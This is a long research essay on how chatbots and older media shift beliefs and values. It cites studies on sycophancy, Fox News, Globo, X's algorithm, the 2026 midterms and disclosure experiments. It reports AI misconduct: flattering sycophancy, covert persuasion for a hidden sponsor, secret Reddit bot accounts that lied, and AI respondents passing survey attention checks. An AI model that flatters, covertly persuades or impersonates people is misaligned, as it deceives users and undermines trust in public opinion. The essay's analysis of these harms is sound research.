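| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, averaging 3.76 for satisfaction compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. The other three versions' ratings didn't differ significantly. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its disagreement.

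The experiments seem to conflict over whether people like sycophancy, but they compared different things. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that took the other side. The other two teams started with ordinary chatbots, which already agree with people a lot, and found that more agreement did not increase approval. Approval probably rises with agreement up to about the level of current chatbots, then levels off or falls. This suggests that pursuing good ratings won't keep making chatbots more sycophantic, though it may have helped make them as sycophantic as they are now. It also means that ratings are nearly useless for telling agreeable chatbots apart. Naveed and Fain's participants gave similar ratings to two versions of a chatbot, one that was right 60% of the time under pressure and one that was right 9% of the time.

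### Tests that don't ask the user

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, and suggests studying patterns across a user's conversations rather than in single exchanges.

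Published sycophancy tests often compare two responses from the same chatbot. In one test that Naveed and Fain used, the chatbot comments on the same poem, argument or piece of mathematics twice, once after the user has said "I really like" it. If the user's opinion made no difference, the comment that followed it would be the more positive one about half the time. For the model without special instructions, it was more positive in 95% of comparisons, excluding ties. In another test, the chatbot is given the same conflict from each side in turn. The strongly sycophantic version told both sides that they weren't at fault in 63% of cases, compared with 25% for the version without special instructions and 19% for the one told to put accuracy first. The ideal score is above zero because sometimes neither side is at fault.

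These tests work even if nobody knows how good the poem is or who was right in the quarrel, so they suit questions of taste and morals that have no agreed answer. The chatbot also can't improve its score by winning over the user. However, some of the tests use another AI model as the judge, as Naveed and Fain did when they used GPT-4o to decide which comment was more positive.

The tests measure whether a chatbot's answers change to suit the user, so they can't detect one that pushes all users toward the same view. A chatbot that urged every resident of the housing town to support the flats, whatever they thought beforehand, would pass the tests.

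## Evidence from elections, language, polls and earlier media

A chatbot that pushed all its users the same way might still leave traces in public records, such as election results, birth figures or recordings of speech. To spot them, researchers would need to know what the records would have looked like without the chatbot, but they can't make half a country live without AI for ten years to find out. Researchers who study older media have the same problem, and some got around it by finding places that a new channel happened to reach late.

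### Fox News and the 2000 election

The conservative Fox News Channel launched in October 1996. Cable companies had room for a limited number of channels and signed contracts with Fox at different times, so neighbouring towns often got the channel in different years. By November 2000, AT&T Broadband, which had bought a company that signed early, offered it in 32.5% of its towns, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia, which signed late.

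DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, used this unevenness to study voting in 9,256 towns. They calculated how much the Republican share of the presidential vote, R, changed in each town between 1996 and 2000, then compared towns that had Fox News with similar towns that didn't:

(R₂₀₀₀ − R₁₉₉₆ with Fox News) − (R₂₀₀₀ − R₁₉₉₆ without it)

The vote shifted by 3.5 percentage points overall between the two elections. Subtracting the part of that shift that happened everywhere leaves a Fox News effect of between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

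The method works only if the two groups of towns would otherwise have changed in the same way. To check this, DellaVigna and Kaplan ran the same comparison on earlier pairs of elections, when Fox News couldn't have had an influence, and found no effect. That is good evidence that the channel hadn't just gone to towns already becoming more conservative. However, an earlier draft of their paper found no effect in 2000 either, so the result may depend somewhat on the data and methods.

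A half-point shift can reflect substantial persuasion, because most people in these towns didn't watch Fox News and many who did were already Republicans. If the channel's arrival gets 10% of a town to watch, and half of those viewers would have voted Republican anyway, the extra 0.5 points must come from the other 5%, so the channel persuaded one in ten of them. If only 4% of the town watches, it persuaded one in four. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates therefore vary widely with the definition of a viewer. They estimate that Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers if a viewer is anyone who recalled watching in the past week, but 11% to 28% if a viewer is someone whose diary recorded at least half an hour of watching.

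The effect was no smaller in 2004, which counts against the idea that viewers were misled at first and then learned to allow for the channel's slant. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion trials, by contrast, most of the effect of a single conversation had faded within months. The channel's effect may have lasted longer because television repeats its message every day.

The study doesn't show whether Fox News made voters better or worse informed. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out that the channel's arrival changed the political information available in a town whether Fox News was biased to the right or was in the centre while the other networks were biased to the left. They estimate that Fox News moved about 200,000 votes nationwide and was probably decisive in an extremely close election. Their paper came out in 2007, when the winner was well into his second term.

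### Brazilian soap operas

La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, used a similar method to study births. The television network Globo had a near monopoly on Brazilian soap operas, which typically attracted 60 to 80 million viewers. In 115 that aired between 1965 and 1999, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and another 21% had one. Real families were much larger. The average Brazilian woman would have had 5.8 children at 1970 birth rates and 2.9 at 1991 rates.

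Globo's signal reached different areas in different years, partly because Brazilian governments gave broadcasting licences to political allies. This helped La Ferrara and colleagues isolate Globo's effect, since politicians rewarding allies were unlikely to be choosing areas where birth rates were about to fall. They found that having the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 0.6 percentage points, or 6% of the average, which is similar to the effect of two extra years of schooling. Births in an area didn't start to fall before Globo arrived.

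Several results suggest that births fell partly because of the soap operas' stories, and not only because television, for example, gave couples something else to do in the evening. A rival network that showed mostly Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their children after that year's soap opera characters. The fall in births was also larger among women close in age to the main female characters. These results are only suggestive, as La Ferrara and colleagues say, but together they are hard to explain by television ownership alone.

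The effect was largest among women aged 35 to 44 and insignificant among those under 25, so women were mostly stopping having children earlier rather than starting later. It is much harder to tell whether this was good for them. A woman who stopped at three children might have learned from television that a small family was possible, and would have chosen one years earlier had she known. Or the programmes might have changed how many children she wanted. The census recorded only births, so it can't be used to distinguish these cases. If the programmes did change what she wanted, asking her afterwards whether she was glad would raise the same problem as in the housing town.

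### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Unlike Globo, social media companies can vary what each person sees. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, an experiment on the social network X in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned about 5,000 active American users to one of two feed settings for seven weeks. One showed posts in chronological order, and the other showed posts chosen by X's algorithm.

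People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved to the right on several current issues. They became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as crime and immigration, and about seven points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists and fewer from traditional news organisations. Switching didn't detectably change which party people identified with.

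Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it stopped choosing their posts. A company that tested its influence only by switching the algorithm off for a random group of users might therefore conclude that the algorithm had never influenced anyone. Similarly, if a town's residents stopped using a chatbot for seven weeks and their opinions stayed the same, the chatbot might have had no effect on them or a lasting one.

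The experiment took seven weeks, but its results weren't published in a journal until 2026, and X could have changed its algorithm many times by then. Like the studies of Fox News and Globo, the experiment measured a shift in views but not whether the shift was an improvement. Conservative and liberal readers would probably disagree about that, and more participants wouldn't resolve it.

### Teenagers and social media

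Feedback can be slow even when nearly everyone agrees on what counts as harm. Depression and self-harm are bad by almost any standard, hospitals record some cases, and depressed teenagers seldom come to think that depression is good. According to the US government's survey of high-school students, the share who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 28% in 2011 to 42% in 2021. Smartphones and social media spread among teenagers over roughly the same period, but researchers still disagree about how much of the increase these technologies caused.

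In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in mental illness among teenagers. The psychologist Candice Odgers replies that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that mental health problems may lead teenagers to use social media more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research didn't support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population, though it didn't conclude that social media was safe.

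Some of the best evidence again comes from a technology reaching some places before others. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college over about two and a half years. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared surveys of students at colleges that got it early and late. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. The paper came out 18 years after Facebook's launch. It studied college students using an early version of the site on computers, whereas the current dispute is mostly about younger people watching videos on phones.

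Researchers can also pay people to quit social media. But a teenager who quits alone may miss her friends' plans, while one whose whole school quits may see her friends more often. Leonardo Bursztyn, one of the economists who ran the Riyadh study, showed how large this difference can be in an experiment with other colleagues. The average student wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone, including themselves, give it up. An experiment that removes one student at a time would therefore miss an effect that depends on everyone using TikTok, and a company that treated heavy use as approval would be badly misled.

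Governments have begun to act before the dispute is settled. In December 2025, Australia began requiring platforms to bar children under 16 from having accounts. The rule could eventually provide useful evidence, but it took effect nationwide at once, so researchers will have to compare Australian children with slightly older ones or with children abroad. If it takes more than a decade to work out how an app affects sadness, which people can report and want to avoid, it will presumably take longer to work out how chatbots affect loyalty, ambition or taste.

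### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (October 2025) predicted that one side would use AI much more than the other in the 2026 US elections, and that even partial success at automating persuasion could give that side a systematic advantage. It described Republicans as better placed to benefit. The prediction of uneven use was right. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that this total was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle, and that 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with Republicans.

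The true total is probably higher. The Wesleyan Media Project found AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for visual signs of AI (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). These methods miss ads that look ordinary and carry no label. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cites a report that more than 70% of AI campaign videos didn't disclose their use of AI. Campaigns had some reason to leave the label off, since in a study described in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, voters were significantly more distrustful of videos with an AI disclaimer.

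Some campaigns also used chatbots to text voters. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted voters it had identified as undecided and invited them to ask a virtual assistant about her. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 1%, replied. Tadepalli cites a CBS News report that one campaign got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted.

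Companies that sell these services give higher figures. A partner at one of them, Vector Political, said in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* that 5% to 10% of people reply and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The figures are consistent if he counts only longer exchanges as conversations, because his percentages imply 12,500 to 50,000 of them. In that case, about 1% of the texts led to anything like the conversations in persuasion trials.

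Taylor won easily, but the win is almost no evidence of whether the chatbot changed votes. If one in ten of the people who replied changed their vote because of it, that would be about 1,000 votes, or 0.1% of the people who received texts. The group could have measured the effect by texting voters in a random half of precincts and comparing the results. But if precinct results typically vary by three percentage points for other reasons, it would have needed more than 14,000 precincts to distinguish a 0.1-point effect from chance. Campaigns can measure reply rates much more easily, so they will probably try to improve those.

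### What the results can rule out

Republicans ran most of the AI ads and lost badly. Tadepalli considers the polls more informative than the loss. He argues that if AI messages had been changing minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but they did worse. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their final polling averages by an average of 3.5 points.

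In Texas, for example, AI-made ads showed the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, saying things he had never said. PolitiFact quotes one in which he seems to call Jesus Christ "a radical feminist". The final polling average put him 2.6 points ahead. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) puts his lead at 12.1 points in the count the next day. If the ads lost him votes, other factors must have more than offset the loss.

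But something else often does affect the difference between polls and results. Let a be the number of points that AI persuasion added to the Republicans' margin after the polls, and e the total of everything else that made the polls wrong. Then

a + e = −3.5

Tadepalli's inference requires e to be small, but Morris finds that polls have missed by about 2.8 points on average since 1998. If AI added one point for Republicans, e would have been −4.5, which is quite possible. If it added ten, e would have been −13.5, which would be extraordinary. So the results are good evidence against a very large late effect but weak evidence against a small one. A one-point effect would be larger than that of Fox News in 2000, which DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect only because they had thousands of towns to compare.

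Morris's explanation also makes the polling error less relevant to persuasion. In his own polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the projected result of 14. They had also voted in 2024 in almost the same proportions as the people who turned out in 2026. He concludes that most pollsters reached the right people but wrongly guessed which of them would vote. If he is right, the error came mostly from misjudging turnout, and it doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

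Another problem is that comparing polls with results can detect only persuasion that happened after the polls, or among people the polls missed. By early September, the Wesleyan researchers had already identified almost $80 million of spending on AI-made ads. Anyone those ads persuaded during the summer would have told pollsters their new preference in October, so the final polls would have included the effect.

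The ads are also a poor test of what the persuasion trials measured. An AI-made video is a short advertisement that the viewer can't ask questions of, and campaigns may have used AI mainly to make it cheaply. Many people also asked chatbots about politics with no campaign involved. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reports that voters now ask candidates whether something ChatGPT said about them is true, and that some campaigns monitor what ChatGPT and Google's AI say. Advertising figures don't include this use of chatbots, which could have helped either party.

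Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. The report described five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also doubts that the many AI-run accounts on social media change anyone's mind. These examples support his view, but the operations that get caught are likely to be the clumsier ones, and he would not have recognized a persuasive account as AI if it passed for a person.

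There is at least one counterexample. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes how researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. The accounts outperformed 98% of users at changing people's minds, partly by lying, and one pretended to be a rape victim. However, the researchers didn't have to win people's attention, because users go to that forum to have their views challenged. Linch still thinks AI's overall persuasive ability in the real world is between that of an average person and an average professional.

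Tadepalli claims more broadly that persuasion is one of the few "fuzzy" skills whose tests can be checked against real-world evidence. This is true of tests of whether persuasion works. A chatbot can affect an election's official count only by changing how people vote, and a company could use such counts to make its systems more persuasive. But the counts don't show whether voters had accurate beliefs about the candidates or whether the country was better off for their choices.

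### Chatbot words in human speech

Words leave a more detailed record than votes. Chatbots use some words unusually often, including "delve", "realm", "underscore" and "meticulous". If people pick these up from chatbots, the words should become more common in speech. *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a study by Yakura, Brinkmann and other researchers, several of them at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. They analysed 740,000 hours of recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release, including YouTube talks and podcasts, and found that people had begun to use such words more, even on religious podcasts.

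Speech is better evidence than writing of whether chatbots change the way people use language. If "delve" becomes more common in scientific papers, the reason may be that chatbots are writing parts of them. Speakers may also read from scripts that chatbots wrote, but this is less likely in conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) therefore studied 22 million words from conversational podcasts about science and technology. They found a moderate increase after 2022 in words associated with AI writing.

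The study also compared words instead of people, because few podcast hosts were out of reach of chatbots or of people who used them. For each word that chatbots favour, it looked at synonyms that they don't favour. If speakers had just begun to discuss subjects that call for such words, the synonyms should have become more common too, but they didn't change consistently in either direction. This makes a change of subject an unlikely explanation, although some of the favoured words may already have been coming into fashion, and chatbots may have picked up that trend.

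This is some of the clearest evidence that AI has changed behaviour across a society. It appeared quickly, within about three years of ChatGPT's release, because people speak constantly and podcasts record them. It is hard to say what the change means for anything else. The accuracy question hardly arises, since saying "delve" instead of "dig" doesn't make a statement more or less true. On the value question, few people would mind hearing one word more often, but Yakura warns that language could become less diverse, and that the text used to train later models could too.

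People may pick up a chatbot's vocabulary without picking up its opinions. Yakura argues that the shift in language could also reshape thinking and public discourse, but the recordings don't test this. Researchers could test it by checking whether speakers who adopt more of these words also move toward the positions chatbots tend to favour on topics unrelated to language. Even if they did, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbots had persuaded them or whether people who already agreed with chatbots used them more.

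### Surveys that AI fills in

Votes and words are indirect evidence of what people believe, and researchers usually ask people directly. Most surveys are now online, and many pay volunteers a small fee. Some people who want the money have long answered at random or lied about who they are. In one online survey, 20% of Americans under 30 seemed to agree that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked the same question in 2024 of people it had recruited at random by post, 3% agreed.

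Pollsters catch careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly disagree" on a particular line. In a 2025 paper, the political scientist Sean Westwood tested whether these checks also catch AI. His AI respondent took on an invented person's age, income and politics, remembered its earlier answers and imitated human typing and mouse movements. It passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. Each completed survey cost about five cents, far less than many surveys pay respondents.

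A few dozen fake responses can change who leads a poll in a close race. If a poll of 1,500 people shows one candidate ahead by 49% to 47%, she leads by 30 people, so adding 31 fake supporters of her opponent would put him ahead. Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change the leader in each of seven major national polls before the 2024 election.

Support on most issues isn't that close, so changing it takes more. If a fraction f of responses come from AI, the survey reports

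(1 − f) × the true share + f × the AI's share

Suppose the housing town's true support for the flats has stayed at 35%, but 10% of survey responses come from AI and all of those support the flats. The survey would report 41.5%. A council comparing this with a January survey that had no AI responses would wrongly conclude that residents had changed their minds. This distortion needn't be planned. If people who just want the fee used the same model to fill in surveys about everything, its typical answers would gradually appear in measurements of public opinion.

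Real people also use chatbots to help them answer. In a study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, about a third of participants recruited through a popular research website said they had used one to answer open-ended questions. Such answers may partly reflect what the person thinks, and it's unclear how researchers should count them. Telling people about AI can also change how they behave. *Role Reversals* describes a study in which people were more likely to reject an unfair split of money, at a cost to themselves, if they thought their choices would train an AI.

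Westwood's results show that AI respondents could do this, but not how many surveys already contain them. Elections occasionally let pollsters check their surveys. In 2026 the people Morris's polls rated most likely to vote closely matched the actual electorate, so fake respondents probably hadn't distorted those polls much. But for questions such as whether people trust their neighbours or how many children they want, a survey is often the only measurement, and pollsters have nothing to compare it with.

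Pollsters could go back to recruiting people by post or interviewing them in person, as some already do. This is much more expensive, but it would keep out most fake respondents. It wouldn't help with real people whose opinions a chatbot has influenced, because they would pass every identity check and answer honestly.

### Finding people AI hasn't reached

DellaVigna and Kaplan could study the effect of Fox News by using the towns that didn't have it yet, which were most of them, as a comparison group. ChatGPT became available in much of the world in November 2022, and more than a billion people now use AI, so researchers have to find a comparison group another way.

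Some people still avoid AI for religious reasons or live where they can't get it. They usually differ from AI users in many other ways, so researchers would do better to compare changes in the two groups' views than the views themselves. Even then, people who don't use AI can pick up its influence from people who do. In the housing town, suppose support is 35% in both groups in January. By June it is 65% among the two-thirds of residents who used the chatbot and 50% among the rest, a difference of 15 points. The chatbot's users may have caused the 15-point rise among the rest by persuading them, in which case the chatbot raised support among its users by 30 points and the comparison misses half of that. But if the newspaper raised support by 15 points in both groups, the comparison correctly gives the chatbot's effect as 15 points.

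Comparing separate communities would reduce this problem, because people in one town mostly talk to each other. The best candidates are places that lost or gained access for reasons unrelated to their residents' views. In the spring of 2023, for example, ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks during a dispute with the data protection authority. Four weeks is long enough to study how people work without it, but probably far too short to study changes in their values. People who lose access to a system may also keep the views they got from it, as the experiment on X showed.

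Companies could create better comparison groups by releasing new systems at different times in different places. Suppose a company chose 200 towns, gave a new chatbot to a random 100 of them and made the others wait a year. Researchers could then measure its effect on whole communities, including people who never used it. Companies already test new versions on random samples of individual users, so they would mainly need to randomise by town and measure more than ratings and use. They would lose a year of sales in half the towns, and they might not like the results.

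A staggered release would still miss any effect that takes longer than the delay to appear. The Globo research looked at changes up to ten years after the signal arrived, and no company is likely to wait that long. A staggered release would also compare the new chatbot only with what people in the other towns already used. If every chatbot on the market pushed people in the same direction, both groups of towns would change together, and the comparison would not detect it.

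Surveys, letters and recordings from before November 2022 show what people thought before chatbots were common, and no new system can influence those records. Researchers could ask the same questions again and compare the answers. This would reveal change but not its cause, because much else has changed since then, including wars and prices. Archives also overrepresent people who wrote a lot, and they lack answers to questions nobody asked. To create a baseline for the next decade, researchers could record what people value now, in detail and in their own words, though many of those people have already used chatbots for years.

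A language model trained only on older text could partly fill the gaps, because researchers can ask it new questions. Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed in 2024 that psychologists use such models to study the minds of people in past societies. A model trained on nothing written after 2021 could repeatedly judge a chatbot's argument about the flats by roughly 2021's standards, which the chatbot would not have shaped. But the model would imitate what people published rather than what they thought. It might also reject an argument just because its training text lacked later evidence, so researchers would have to give it the new facts first.

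Researchers would also have to decide how much weight to give disapproving answers from a model trained only on text from before 1913. Its answers might well oppose women voting, and hardly anyone would now treat that as evidence that giving women the vote was a mistake.

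## Judging how an opinion was formed

People can still ask how a change in values came about, even if neither old standards nor new ones can settle whether it was an improvement. A judge who doesn't know whether a confession is true can throw it out if the police obtained it by threats, because the threats might have produced it either way. Similarly, an investigator can find out who instructed a chatbot, what it left out and whether its users knew its purpose, and those facts stay the same whatever the chatbot persuaded its users to believe.

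### Cakes, trials and bets

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In perfect procedural justice, an independent standard defines the right result and a procedure guarantees it. For example, if one person cuts a cake and another chooses a piece, each gets at least half by their own estimate. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard, but no procedure guarantees the right result. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but no rules of evidence always achieve this. In pure procedural justice, the procedure is the only standard. If people place a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the result is fair whoever ends up with the money. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, illustrates this third kind with a lottery.

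Dividing a cake is a poor model for changes in values, because nobody knows a procedure that guarantees good changes. Even the cake procedure would fail if the person cutting could persuade the other to prefer the smaller slice.

Whether the trial or the bet is a better model depends partly on whether questions about values have right answers. If they do, a change in values is like a trial after which nobody ever learns whether the defendant was guilty. Real courts sometimes learn this, for example from DNA tests, and can then improve their procedures. If there are no right answers, a change in values is more like a bet, and all that matters is whether the game was honest. But people who bet agree to play and know the rules, while residents who talk to a chatbot that secretly favours the flats haven't agreed to its influence and don't know about it. In either case, the trial is the better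 model for their factual beliefs, such as those about rents or the local school.

### Why fairness isn't enough

A procedure can be perfectly fair without giving anyone a reason to trust its result. In *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, Estlund (1997) points out that nothing is fairer between two options than a coin flip, yet few people would want to settle important laws that way. Adding discussion doesn't solve the problem, because people could debate every option thoroughly and then choose at random among those that anyone still supported. This "post-deliberative coin flip" favours nobody, so someone who cared only about fairness would have no reason to prefer a vote.

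Estlund concludes that people trust voting partly because they expect it to produce better decisions, judged by a standard independent of the vote. He thinks a democratic procedure must be both fair and the best available at finding right answers, on grounds that all reasonable citizens could accept. One reply is that a vote differs from a coin flip simply because it tends to select what most people think best. That difference may be enough for an ordinary election, but it doesn't help in the housing town, where the chatbot has changed what most people think best.

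The objection applies to values as well as laws. Suppose a machine randomly gave each resident a lasting preference for either quiet or newcomers, openly and with everyone's consent. This would involve no bias or deception, but residents would have no reason to think their new priorities were better than their old ones. A good process must also respond to reasons, and checking whether it does seems to require feedback on outcomes again.

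The council could get some of this feedback by testing procedures on questions with known answers. Suppose residents who hear both sides answer 80 out of 100 factual questions about housing correctly, while those who hear one side answer 55. That would be some reason to let residents hear both sides when they set priorities about quiet and newcomers too. The inference depends on whether what helps people get facts right also helps them set priorities, which seems plausible, but nobody can test it directly.

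### Acceptance that power produces

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test, the critical theory principle, for rejecting some opinions without first deciding which procedures are good (*In the Beginning Was the Deed*, 2005). If a group's coercive power makes people accept a justification of that power, their acceptance doesn't count. For example, a government that drills children to obey it can't cite their obedience as evidence that it deserves to rule.

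Critics object that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. Children also learn mathematics partly under compulsion, and mathematics is none the worse for it. In *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams accepts this point and turns the test into a question: would people give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it? He imagines a disadvantaged group reasoning roughly as follows:

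1. We believe that our society is basically just.
2. We believe this only because members of the more powerful group taught us to.
3. They have the authority to teach it only if the society really is just.
4. We can explain why they believe in their own authority, and so why they teach this, without supposing that it is true.

The group then has no reason to accept what it learned. This reasoning gives students much less reason to doubt mathematics teachers, who have no obvious motive to teach false arithmetic. Students can also learn from the lessons how to check the answers without the teacher.

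Williams admits that it is hard to decide when power has "produced" a belief. It is also hard to decide what standard people should use to judge how the belief was formed. If they rely only on their current beliefs, almost anything will pass. Bob, for example, might be grateful after his conversion for how the AI made him a conspiracy theorist. If people have to judge from entirely outside their own point of view, the test adds little to ordinary criticism by outsiders. Williams suggests that they start from what they now believe and question it step by step.

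In *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, Aytac (2021) argues that the principle is really a test for circular reasoning, so it also condemns some cases where nobody dominates anyone. For example, someone might accept a state's authority because she identifies with its power over other people. The state's power has produced her acceptance without coercing her. Aytac considers condemning such cases a flaw in a test of state legitimacy. For chatbots it is probably an advantage, because nobody forces people to use them and the worry is about circularity.

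### Sour grapes

Opinions can also form badly without anyone trying to influence them. *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a 1983 book by the social theorist Jon Elster, begins with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If all that matters is whether people get what they want, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm. But he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him. Elster calls preferences "adaptive" when people adjust them in this way to what is available.

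Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, adds other causes that make a preference less a person's own. People may want something because others want it or because they are used to it, or may reject it just to be different. He admits that he can't say what an autonomous preference is, only what some non-autonomous ones look like. He also separates autonomy from morality, since someone might acquire admirable desires through conformity, and he sees no way to rule out a person who is autonomously spiteful. So even a perfect test of how a preference formed wouldn't show whether the preference is good.

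In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that adaptive preferences are a problem because the influence is covert. The fox in Aesop's fable has to be unaware of the real reason he thinks the grapes are sour. Someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have is different because she has decided on her preferences for herself. Colburn even allows that she might let an expert in covert persuasion shape her preferences, as long as she chose to do so openly. A user who asked a chatbot to make her enjoy running, by whatever tricks worked, would be doing much the same.

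### Both tests in the housing town

Suppose the company building the flats pays for the town's chatbot and has told it to win residents over without disclosing the arrangement. A resident who finds out can apply Williams's reasoning. She puts newcomers ahead of quiet because the chatbot persuaded her, the company profits from that, and the chatbot would have argued the same way even if quiet mattered more. If she has no other reason for her new priorities, she should stop relying on them. But if the chatbot prompted her to visit families on the housing waiting list, she has a reason that doesn't depend on trusting the chatbot.

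Residents might adapt their preferences to the options they have, even without a hidden sponsor. Once the flats are up and the quiet has gone, they may decide that they never cared much about quiet. Or the chatbot may discuss only 400 flats or none, so people who would have liked 150 stop considering it. The council could test for this by credibly offering 150 flats. If enthusiasm for 400 then collapsed, many residents had probably adapted to the choice they were given.

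| Why a resident now puts newcomers first | Williams's test | Elster's account |
|---|---|---|
| She met families on the waiting list | Passes | Passes |
| The company's chatbot persuaded her and hid its purpose | Fails, unless she has other reasons | Unclear, since she may not have adapted to anything |
| The flats are built and the quiet has gone | Arguably fails, if the council cites her approval to justify building them | Fails |
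| All her friends do | Passes, if nobody's power is behind it | Fails, because of conformity |

The resident in the last row could still have better priorities now than she had in January. The two tests can show that her approval is poor evidence for the flats, but not that the flats were a mistake.

### Telling people how a chatbot is influencing them

Williams's question is hypothetical, but some people have actually answered it, such as the users who reread a message Claude had drafted and felt that "it wasn't me". Researchers can come closer to asking everyone by telling a randomly chosen group how a chatbot is trying to influence them.

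Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot in late July 2026. They chose policies on which an earlier experiment had found people relatively easy to persuade. They presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign and instructed it to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. The chatbot behaved the same way for everyone, and only the disclosure varied.

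| What participants saw | Participants | Average shift toward the chatbot's side (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 494 | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label alone made no detectable difference, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points. At least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI anyway. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that rules for persuasive chatbots should also cover the system's goal.

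People who saw the instructions rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale and reported arguing more against the chatbot. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They were not significantly angrier, and they didn't cut the conversation short.

The two experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, from September 2026, used a vaguer message. The researchers warned some participants that someone can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate people, and that its answers may emphasise one side. The first experiment had 1,992 American participants and was about housing policy, including whether they wanted denser housing in their own neighbourhood. In the second, 1,216 participants each discussed one of 15 political topics. Without a warning,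 people's views moved by about 8 points on average. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). They didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

### Recognition or wariness

These results could mean that people recognised bad influence and rejected it, or only that they became warier. Suppose a doctor tells her patients that she earns a fee for each vaccination. Some may then refuse a vaccine they need. The fee is a real reason for caution, but their refusal doesn't show that her advice was bad.

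One result from the second American experiment suggests that the warnings worked by making people wary. The researchers gave some participants the general warning and also told them which way the chatbot would argue. This reduced the change in their views by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. If people had been rejecting this chatbot's influence because they understood it, the specific information should probably have helped more. However, both estimates are imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

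On the other hand, people weren't just reacting to seeing a notice, since the label in the British experiment had no effect. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the chatbot's aim, its methods and its instruction to hide the aim all at once. Their experiment therefore can't show which of these mattered, and people may have reacted mainly to the secrecy.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving people the same warning before they talk to either an accurate chatbot or a misleading one. Suppose each chatbot shifts people's views by 10 points without a warning. If the warning reduced both shifts to 5 points, it would have made people warier of both chatbots. If it reduced the accurate chatbot's shift to 9 points and the misleading one's to 2, it would have made people better at telling the two apart. Neither team has published this comparison.

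The timing also differs from Williams's test. Williams asks whether people would keep a belief they already have, but both teams informed people before the conversation, which may have changed how they listened. Researchers could get closer to his test by showing a random half of participants the chatbot's instructions after the conversation, then asking everyone for their views again. Costello and colleagues did correct people afterwards, but they combined an admission that the AI might have lied with a rebuttal, so it isn't clear how much the admission contributed.

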